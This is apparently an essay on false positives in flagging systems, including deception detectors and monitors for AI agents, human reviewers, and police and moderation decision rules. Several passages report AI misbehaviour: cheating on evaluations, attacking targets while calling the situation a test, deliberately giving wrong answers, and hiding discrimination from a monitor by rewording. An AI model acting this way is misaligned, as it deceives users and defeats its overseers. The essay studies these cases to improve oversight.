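Labels for deception are even less certain, because they depend on what a model believes and is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

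A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden once it is let out. It may want to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. If researchers label its answers deceptive, a detector that correctly recognises only planned deception will appear to miss them.

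Role-play can also cause false positives. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents. The prompt reveals a security breach, and the president then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, and described itself snapping to attention and hiding its nerves. This answer is dishonest under the benchmark's rules, but Gemini may only have been writing fiction.

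When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written a prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for prompts from MASK, but rarely for prompts from real applications. This suggests that Gemini can recognise the MASK scenarios as artificial, although it may not do so unless asked.

In another test, a user says that the right answer to a virology question will help them build a bioweapon, and asks for the answer as a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A label based only on the letter would count this as deception, but a model trying to deceive the user would be very unlikely to explain what it had done.

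A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always ended the roles in the MASK benchmark. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, so its answer was mistaken rather than dishonest.

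Researchers can improve labels by changing one detail and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues did this for sycophancy, where a model gives the answer someone seems to want. They kept only cases where the model answered correctly without a hint but wrongly with one. This shows that the hint caused the error, but not whether the model still knew the right answer.

The chain of thought can provide stronger evidence. If a model writes there that it will hide something from the user, few people would dispute that it is being deceptive. But Smith and colleagues warn that relying on such statements means labelling deception as harmless whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. Correctly flagging such a case would then count as a false positive.

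Some misbehaviour arises by itself, such as models cheating in UK AISI's evaluations. AISI built a monitor to detect this cheating, revised it several times to reduce false positives, and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss cases. The measured miss rate may also be too low, since people are more likely to notice obvious cheating.

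### What deception probes have achieved

A probe could in principle detect deception that a model never writes down. *PreAct-Bench* includes a probe that follows a method published in 2025 by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and two colleagues. This probe reads the activity in one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

The probe scored an average F1 of 0.774, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4 and 0.839 for Gemma 3 27B, which read only the text. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1. Because half the cases in this test are unethical, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667, so 0.774 is a modest result. When the probe saw only the first 40% of the steps before the misconduct, its scores in the five subject areas ranged from 0 to 0.11.

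F1 also doesn't show how many harmless cases the probe flagged. If its sensitivity and precision were both 77.4%, its false positive rate would be 22.6%. At a base rate of 0.1%, about one flag in 300 would be correct.

In an older test, a model plays a trading bot that can act on inside information and then lie to its boss about it. The probe scored 0.862 on this test, while three language models that read the text scored between 0.936 and 0.970. Smith and two colleagues, including Chughtai, who helped develop the probe method, question whether the model's behaviour counts as deception, since it is playing a character throughout.

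Probes may still be useful, because these results come from one open model and from tests in which the text contained enough evidence for other monitors to do well. A fairer test would use deception that leaves no trace in the text, but researchers would then need another way to know that the model was being deceptive.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly notice when a situation looks like a test. A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily act differently because of it.

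Anthropic's investigators examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that they found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

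A test will make misbehaviour look rarer than it is if the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested, and more common than it is if the model behaves worse because it thinks nobody real can be hurt.

Mythos 5 seemed to treat the hacking test as a simulation, but its reasoning did not reliably excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning calls the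 situation a simulation.

This need not conflict with the doubts about role-play, because whether a model's beliefs matter depends on what the label is for. Anyone deciding whether to give a model internet access needs to know whether it will attack people, whatever it believes about them. Someone training a deception detector needs to know whether the model intended to deceive, because a model that believes it is writing fiction makes a bad example.

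If developers took examples of misbehaviour from tests and harmless examples from ordinary use, a detector could also score well just by recognising when a model suspects it is being tested. In ordinary use, it would then flag harmless runs that looked like tests and miss misbehaviour in runs that didn't.

### How models differ from human suspects

A developer can often put a model back in the same situation to see whether it misbehaves again, which police can't do with a suspect. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in one situation, 20 reruns have about a 99% chance of showing the misbehaviour again. If it misbehaves in one run in 1,000, 20 reruns have only a 2% chance, and the developer needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance.

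Reruns show how often a model does something, but not whether doing it was wrong. A monitor that mistakes a harmless habit for sabotage will probably make the same mistake in every rerun, so the extra flags add little evidence. Somebody still has to examine what the model did. The model may also behave differently if it detects that the rerun is a simulation.

Developers can investigate a model in ways that would be impossible or illegal with a person. They can change one sentence in its instructions, question separate copies of it about the same decision, and examine its internal activity. The model's actions are usually on record, so developers can often be sure whether it deleted a file, for example, even if they are unsure why.

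The largest difference is that one confirmed case is evidence about every copy of the model, whereas police who catch one trafficker learn little about whether anyone else is one. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one sabotages a task, the others may do the same in similar circumstances. The developer can then search for more cases, warn users or retrain the model.

This makes low precision much easier to tolerate. Suppose 0.1% of runs are rogue and a monitor performs as well as the best one in StepShield, so that 1.7% of its flags are correct. Reviewers who check 180 random flags have a 95% chance of finding at least one real case. At ten minutes per flag, that takes 30 hours, which is a short time to spend finding out that a widely used model sabotages its users' work.

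The search quickly gets harder as misbehaviour becomes rarer. If only one run in 100,000 is rogue, reviewers need to check about 17,600 flags to have the same chance of seeing a real case, which takes more than 2,900 hours. They also have to recognise that the case is real.

False flags also repeat across copies of a model, so a monitor that misreads a harmless habit may flag it thousands of times. Once a reviewer has understood one of these flags, the developer can correct the monitor or set aside similar flags together. Police can't do the same with suspects, because one person's innocent explanation doesn't clear the others. But a developer who sets aside flags too broadly may also dismiss real cases.

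Low precision is acceptable only when the aim is to learn about the model. If the aim is to stop every harmful act before it happens, each missed run matters because confirming one case doesn't undo the damage from the others. Each missed victim matters to a child protection agency for the same reason.

### What false flags still cost

False flags on AI models still harm people, even though a model can't be jailed or lose custody of a child. Suppose a company used StepShield's best monitor on 10,000 tasks a day, ten of them rogue. The monitor would raise about ten correct flags and 560 false ones. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 95 hours, or a day's work for 12 people, assuming the false alarms didn't tire them. The reviewers would also have to read the private documents and messages of hundreds of users whose agents had done nothing wrong.

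If the monitor stops an agent until somebody has checked the flag, the user has to wait. The wait may not matter if the agent is summarising a report, but stopping it halfway through moving a database could cause damage. The monitor that searched for 847 patterns would have stopped more than three quarters of the clean runs in its test.

False positives can do more lasting harm if developers use them in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. A developer might reduce the reward for every run that the monitor flags. With the same monitor and a 0.1% base rate, about 98% of these penalties would fall on harmless runs.

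The penalties would still discourage rogue behaviour, because the monitor is 17 times as likely to flag a rogue run as a clean one. But they would also discourage any harmless behaviour that the monitor tends to flag. If the monitor often flagged legitimate changes to access permissions, for example, the model might learn to avoid such changes even when a user needed them.

Penalising a model for behaviour that a monitor correctly flags can train the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another copy used the summaries to decide on the applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in a summary. The model stopped mentioning nationality but continued to discriminate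 by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language.

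## When should a flag lead to action?

Any rule for acting on flags has to account for how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely one is. A developer can reasonably review 180 flagged runs to catch one in which an AI model sabotaged a user's work. Even if police had equally accurate flags, arresting 180 people to catch one offender would be unreasonable, because a mistaken arrest does far more harm than a wasted review.

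### The cost-based cut-off

Write p for the probability that a flagged person is guilty, H for the harm of acting against an innocent person, and L for the loss averted by acting on a real case. On average, acting on a flag averts p × L and causes (1 − p) × H. Acting does more good than harm when p × L > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + L)

If arresting an innocent person does 1 unit of harm (H) and arresting a guilty one averts 99 units of loss (L), the police should make an arrest when the probability of guilt exceeds 1%. A quiet check, such as looking through records they already hold, might do only 0.01 units of harm to an innocent person. If the check averts as much loss as an arrest, the cut-off for making it falls to 0.01 / 99.01, or about 0.01%.

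In the city of a million people with 100 offenders, the software flags 90 offenders and 9,999 innocent people, so a flagged person has a 0.9% chance of being guilty. The table totals the harm and the averted loss under three policies.

| Policy | Innocent people affected | Total harm | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest everyone flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 | 8,910 |
| Quietly check everyone flagged | 9,999 | about 100 | 8,910 |
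| Quietly check everyone in the city | 999,900 | 9,999 | 9,900 |

Arresting everyone flagged does slightly more harm than good, because 0.9% is just below the cut-off. Quietly checking the same people prevents about 89 times as much harm as it causes. Checking the whole city without any software almost breaks even, so anyone who accepts these figures for harm must also accept that checking everybody would be justified if the check were slightly less intrusive.

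### The case for tolerating false flags

By this rule, a system can be worth using even if nearly all its flags are wrong. Suppose one in 500 of the requests an AI company blocks is a real attempt to build a biological weapon. Blocking is worthwhile if stopping a real attempt prevents more than 499 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request causes.

An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, while a student whose question the company blocks can usually consult a textbook or a weaker model. Even if only one attempt in a million would have killed a million people, stopping an attempt would prevent one death on average. If 99.8% of flags are wrong, the company wrongly refuses 499 questions for each attempt it stops, and most people would accept that to save a life. The high error rate alone therefore doesn't refute the case for blocking.

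The argument relies on each refusal costing very little, so it is a much weaker reason to report the same users to the police.

### Where the costs go wrong

Small harms add up. If an AI service wrongly blocks 0.05% of a billion requests a day, and each block takes two minutes of the user's time, its users lose about 17,000 hours every day. The rule accounts for this as long as H includes the two minutes. If a company sets H to zero, the rule justifies a block for any flag.

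L is even easier to get wrong, because it is the loss that acting prevents, which can be much smaller than the damage the crime does. If an arrest prevents the crime only one time in ten, L falls from 99 to 9.9 and the cut-off rises from 1% to about 9%. In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, nobody knows whether telling the police would have prevented the attack.

Research on bail suggests that the difference can be large. Pollanen cites a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which relied on American courts assigning judges to defendants more or less at random. It found that releasing defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained increased violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. At that rate, courts would have to detain about 200 such defendants to prevent one violent crime. Pollanen's own estimate is eight or nine, but it assumes that detention prevents an offence whenever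 the flag is right. The two figures also describe different groups, since defendants whom a tool rates as high risk should be more dangerous than borderline ones.

Estimates of L for a disaster that has never happened can differ by a factor of thousands, so anyone who wants to act can choose a high one. It helps to use the precision to calculate how large L would have to be to justify acting. Arresting everyone flagged in the city makes sense only if arresting an offender averts at least 111 times as much harm as arresting an innocent person causes. People can discuss whether that is plausible without agreeing on an exact value for L.

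Courts already demand far more certainty for severe actions. Under American federal law, a court can detain a defendant as dangerous only on "clear and convincing evidence". In a survey that Pollanen cites, federal judges put this standard at about 75% on average. By the cost rule, a 75% cut-off means that jailing a harmless person does three times as much harm as jailing a dangerous one prevents. Pollanen also cites Stevenson and Mayson, whose cost-benefit analysis of pretrial detention put the cut-off well above 50%. A 1% cut-off may suit a record check, but that doesn't justify using it for detention.

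### How rarity affects human reviewers

Companies and police usually rely on people to filter out false flags before anything serious happens. Reviewers' accuracy depends partly on what share of the flags they see are real. That share is the software's precision, so a tool whose flags are often false may also make its reviewers less reliable.

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to missing more targets when targets are rare, which in some circumstances happens because searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly.

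Extremely rare targets are even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Rarity can also make people see threats that aren't there. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 48 students to judge whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. For half of the students, the share of faces from the threatening end of the scale fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment. These students began to see threats in faces they would have considered harmless at the start. In another experiment, students acting as an ethics board rejected more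 of the ambiguous research proposals once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

The effect was hard to suppress. In a version of the experiment with blue and purple dots, Levari and colleagues told some participants to judge the dots consistently and offered others a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. Both groups still began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer.

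Feedback seems to explain why the two lines of research conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, they noticed their false alarms and became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue, but without feedback they became more willing. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found much the same when people searched for a letter T among Ls. Without feedback, rarer targets led to more false alarms and no reliable change in misses.

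Someone who reviews suspected grooming or trafficking seldom learns what happened. These results suggest that such reviewers will confirm more borderline flags as real cases become rarer, even though those flags are then more likely to be false. A team that hears only about the cases it missed might confirm even more of them. But these are inferences from experiments in which people judged dots, letters and faces, and no participant risked sending an innocent person to jail.

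### Reviewers who face constant false alarms

Constant false alarms may damage people's judgement less than the baggage experiments suggest. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) had 51 people decide which alerts from a simulated intrusion detection system were real attacks. The share of false alerts was 50% for one group and 96% for the other, a rate closer to what security analysts face at work.

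The group with more false alarms caught nearly all the attacks, while the other group caught about 90%. The first group was slower, and a smaller share of the alerts it escalated were real. However, the two groups were about equally good at dismissing false alarms, so its lower precision is largely due to the base rate.

Roden's result is encouraging but uncertain. When only 4% of alerts are real, each participant sees few attacks, so one or two mistakes would change the detection rate considerably. Roden also cites an earlier study of malicious emails in which people were least accurate when such emails were rarest. A single experimental session also can't show how dismissing false alarms every day for a year affects someone.

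### Recent evidence on people who check AI

Reviewers readily reject bad flags when they can easily see or hear the mistake. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI models looked for faults in 120 AI-generated product adverts and people reviewed the flags. The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags for faulty pronunciation, or 82%. They deferred to the AI more once they had accepted a flag, and kept its description of the type of fault 91% of the time. The flags also helped, because a reviewer who worked without them marked far fewer scenes.

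People can struggle to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained people on pairs of faces that commercial facial recognition software had scored as similar. Participants wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that passed only the software's loosest setting, and 21% of those that passed a much stricter one. They recognised only 67% of the true matches. A reviewer is therefore about 8 times as likely to say "same person" for a true match as for a false match from the first group, and about 3 times as likely as for one from the second.

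Reviewers miss a larger share of false matches at strict settings because the remaining ones involve people who look very much alike. Edakoth and colleagues warn that this raises the risk in police work. The strict setting is still much safer overall because it produces about a hundredth as many false matches. Even with weaker review, roughly a fortieth as many errors get past both the software and the reviewer.

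The researchers chose the most difficult pairs at each setting, so the results understate how well reviewers would do on typical pairs. But they used good photographs and didn't tell the reviewers whether the software had found a match. Police officers usually know that it has, which may make them more inclined to agree.

That inclination is called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured it in military cadets and members of the public, who identified aeroplanes and then received advice that was sometimes wrong. People switched to the wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are fairly low, but the participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, which a moderator can't do when a case is already marked "child exploitation" on opening.

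People who supervise AI agents can also miss mistakes even when they work hard to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A reviewer's confidence and the time they spend on a case are therefore poor measures of whether they got it right.

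People who have to approve every action get used to the requests and start approving them without looking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named this approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight. Microsoft has proposed that agents ask a person only about actions that are uncertain or could have a large impact.

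Most of this evidence comes from volunteers doing artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this as a weakness of the whole field. The evidence supports using reviewers, since even untrained people caught about four fifths of the hardest false face matches, but it gives no reason to assume that a human reviewer makes a weak flag safe to act on.

### Planting known cases

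Airports test their screeners by adding pictures of guns and explosives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one of these pictures learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores are too low have to retrain. A company could similarly test its moderators by mixing into their work old cases with known outcomes, including innocent cases that look suspicious.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planted cases also improve detection. The 102 participants searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of the Ts when the researchers added either 50 displays that all contained a T or a block of 50 in which half did, and gave feedback on the added displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

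However, planted cases mainly helped people find targets that resembled them. A moderator who practises on old grooming cases may get no better at spotting a new kind. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short periods when targets were common and people got feedback helped them find rare targets. These periods also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that screening with added test cases found no more cancers than having a second person read each scan.

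Planting cases is one of the better-tested safeguards, but researchers have mostly measured whether it reduces misses. An organisation that wants to protect innocent people should plant innocent cases too and count how often reviewers confirm them as wrongdoing.

### Waiting for repeated signals

A company can wait for further flags before acting, since an innocent user is less likely to be flagged several times than once. Suppose software flags 1% of innocent users each month, and its errors are independent from month to month. About 11% of innocent users will get at least one flag in a year, but only about 0.02% will get three or more.

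If a company bans anyone with three flags and old flags never expire, about 12% of innocent users will lose their accounts within ten years. A better rule takes into account how close together the flags are.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* uses a mathematical model to work out how long a company should wait before it acts on an intrusion alert. The best policy is hard to apply in practice, so the paper also derives a simpler one. In simulations, which involved no real users or hackers, the simpler policy did better than both a policy based on Bayes' rule and one that acts after a fixed number of alerts.

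Waiting for more flags fails when the same innocent habit causes all of them. A parent who photographs a child's rash each week for a doctor will soon have more flags than a careful offender. Waiting is also a poor choice if the suspected crime could happen tomorrow, because L shrinks each day. It suits slow, repeated wrongdoing such as fraud better than a threat to attack a school.

### Independent corroboration

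Police can look for evidence from another source instead of waiting. In the city, a flag leaves the odds of guilt at 1 to 111. The new evidence would have to be 111 times as common among flagged offenders as among flagged innocent people to make guilt as likely as innocence. A witness identification with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the probability of guilt only to about 5%.

If the flag concerns an illegal image, finding the same image on the suspect's own computer would usually be strong enough evidence. But police often have to search the person's home to get it, which is one of the harms that corroboration is meant to prevent. So they should start with evidence they can get quietly, such as whether the suspect was in the right town or whether the time attached to an IP address is correct. Either check might have spared some of the innocent people police arrested in the cases described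 earlier.

A second opinion on the same material is not independent corroboration. The human check that EU law requires for suspected new abuse images can catch pictures that the software misread, but it adds no information about why someone took a picture.

The reasoning behind corroboration is sound, but field evidence for it is limited. Michigan's accusations of benefit fraud were wrong less often when staff were involved, but staff may have received the clearer cases and may not have looked for new evidence. A fair test would randomly assign some low-risk flags to an extra check and compare the outcomes.

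### Milder responses first

An organisation can match its response to the strength of the evidence. It might start with a private review, then limit one feature of an account, and suspend the account or call the police only if the evidence gets stronger.

The cost rule supports this more strongly than it first appears to, because the extra harm of each step has to be weighed against the extra loss it averts. Suppose arresting an offender averts a loss of 99 and arresting an innocent person does a harm of 1, while a quiet check averts 90% of the loss and does a harm of 0.01. Compared with the check, an arrest averts another 9.9 if the person is guilty but does 0.99 more harm if the person is innocent. The cut-off for arrest is then a probability of guilt of 0.99 / (0.99 + 9.9), or about 9%. It would be 1% if the only alternative were to do nothing.

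AI companies have put part of this into practice. Anthropic's two-stage classifier keeps refusals low on live traffic. But OpenAI has not published evidence on whether ending worrying conversations or pausing accounts prevents violence, or on how many harmless users these steps affect.

Mild responses have their own risks. A company may use them far more freely because each one seems harmless, and a warning can prompt an offender to delete the evidence or move to another service. If a warning makes a later arrest impossible, its L is lower than it seems and may be negative.

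### Notice and appeal

People can't correct a mistake they don't know about. An organisation should tell the person what it thinks they did and give them a realistic way to reply. Michigan's fraud questionnaires often gave people no realistic way to reply, because they were sent to abandoned online accounts.

A good appeals process reduces H, but only for people who use it and win. Suppose half of those wrongly suspended get their accounts back within a day and suffer a tenth of the harm they otherwise would. The average harm, H, then falls from 1 to 0.55. With L at 99, the cut-off falls from 1% to about 0.55%, so even a fairly successful appeals process would not justify acting on a much weaker flag.

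Appeals reverse some mistakes, but published figures such as Meta's don't show how many innocent people are left with a wrong decision. To find out, a company could have a separate team review a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

Appeals also come too late to undo the worst harms, such as a night in jail or the loss of a child's trust. A police referral therefore needs stronger checks beforehand than an account suspension, which an appeal can reverse. Investigators may also have good reason to delay notifying a suspect if the notice would put a child in danger. An independent official could then review the case while the suspect is still unaware of it.

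### Random audits and published precision

Auditors can estimate precision directly by investigating a random sample of flags. If they can establish the truth in each case, 400 flags are enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Michigan's review of its fraud findings shows how much an audit can reveal, although the agency did it only under outside pressure.

Auditors should also reopen some of the cases that reviewers dismissed. Otherwise a team could improve its precision by dismissing every difficult case. The auditors should be independent, because a company that audits itself may repeat its reviewers' mistakes or have a reason to overlook them.

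Pollanen proposes printing the precision on every risk report a judge sees. For a typical violence tool and a 3% base rate, the judge would read that the flag is correct about one time in nine, well below "more likely than not", and that courts would detain nine people to prevent one violent offence.

The label might stop judges from confusing sensitivity with precision, but Pollanen has not tested whether it changes their decisions. Levari and colleagues found that warning people about a different bias didn't remove it. Researchers could give judges the same invented case files with and without the label and compare their decisions.

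Pollanen also recommends that courts not use a "high risk for violence" flag to support a confident decision to detain someone if the flag's precision is below 20%. This would rule out most current tools at realistic base rates. A 20% cut-off would still be very low for detention, because it implies that failing to detain a dangerous person is four times as bad as jailing a harmless one. It makes more sense as a minimum standard for showing a judge the flag at all.

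### When to switch a system off

An organisation can decide in advance what results would make it stop using a system. With H at 1 and L at 99, it should stop acting on flags if their precision falls below 1%. If 300 randomly chosen flags included no real cases, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that precision was below 1%. The organisation could still use the flags for quiet checks, which have a much lower cut-off.

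It should set this limit before the system goes into use. Once the system is running, staff who have invested in it can always argue that L is larger than they thought, or that the next flag might be a real case. The limit also needs a deadline, because a system that raises few flags could take years to produce 300 to check. The British Transport Police, whose cameras raised no correct alerts, could have decided beforehand how many faces it was willing to scan without a correct alert.

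No organisation described so far has published a stopping rule based on precision. The EU's temporary exemption for scanning private messages comes closest, because it expires unless lawmakers renew it. The expiry date doesn't depend on how accurate the scanning is, but lawmakers could make renewal conditional on companies auditing a random sample of their reports and publishing the results.
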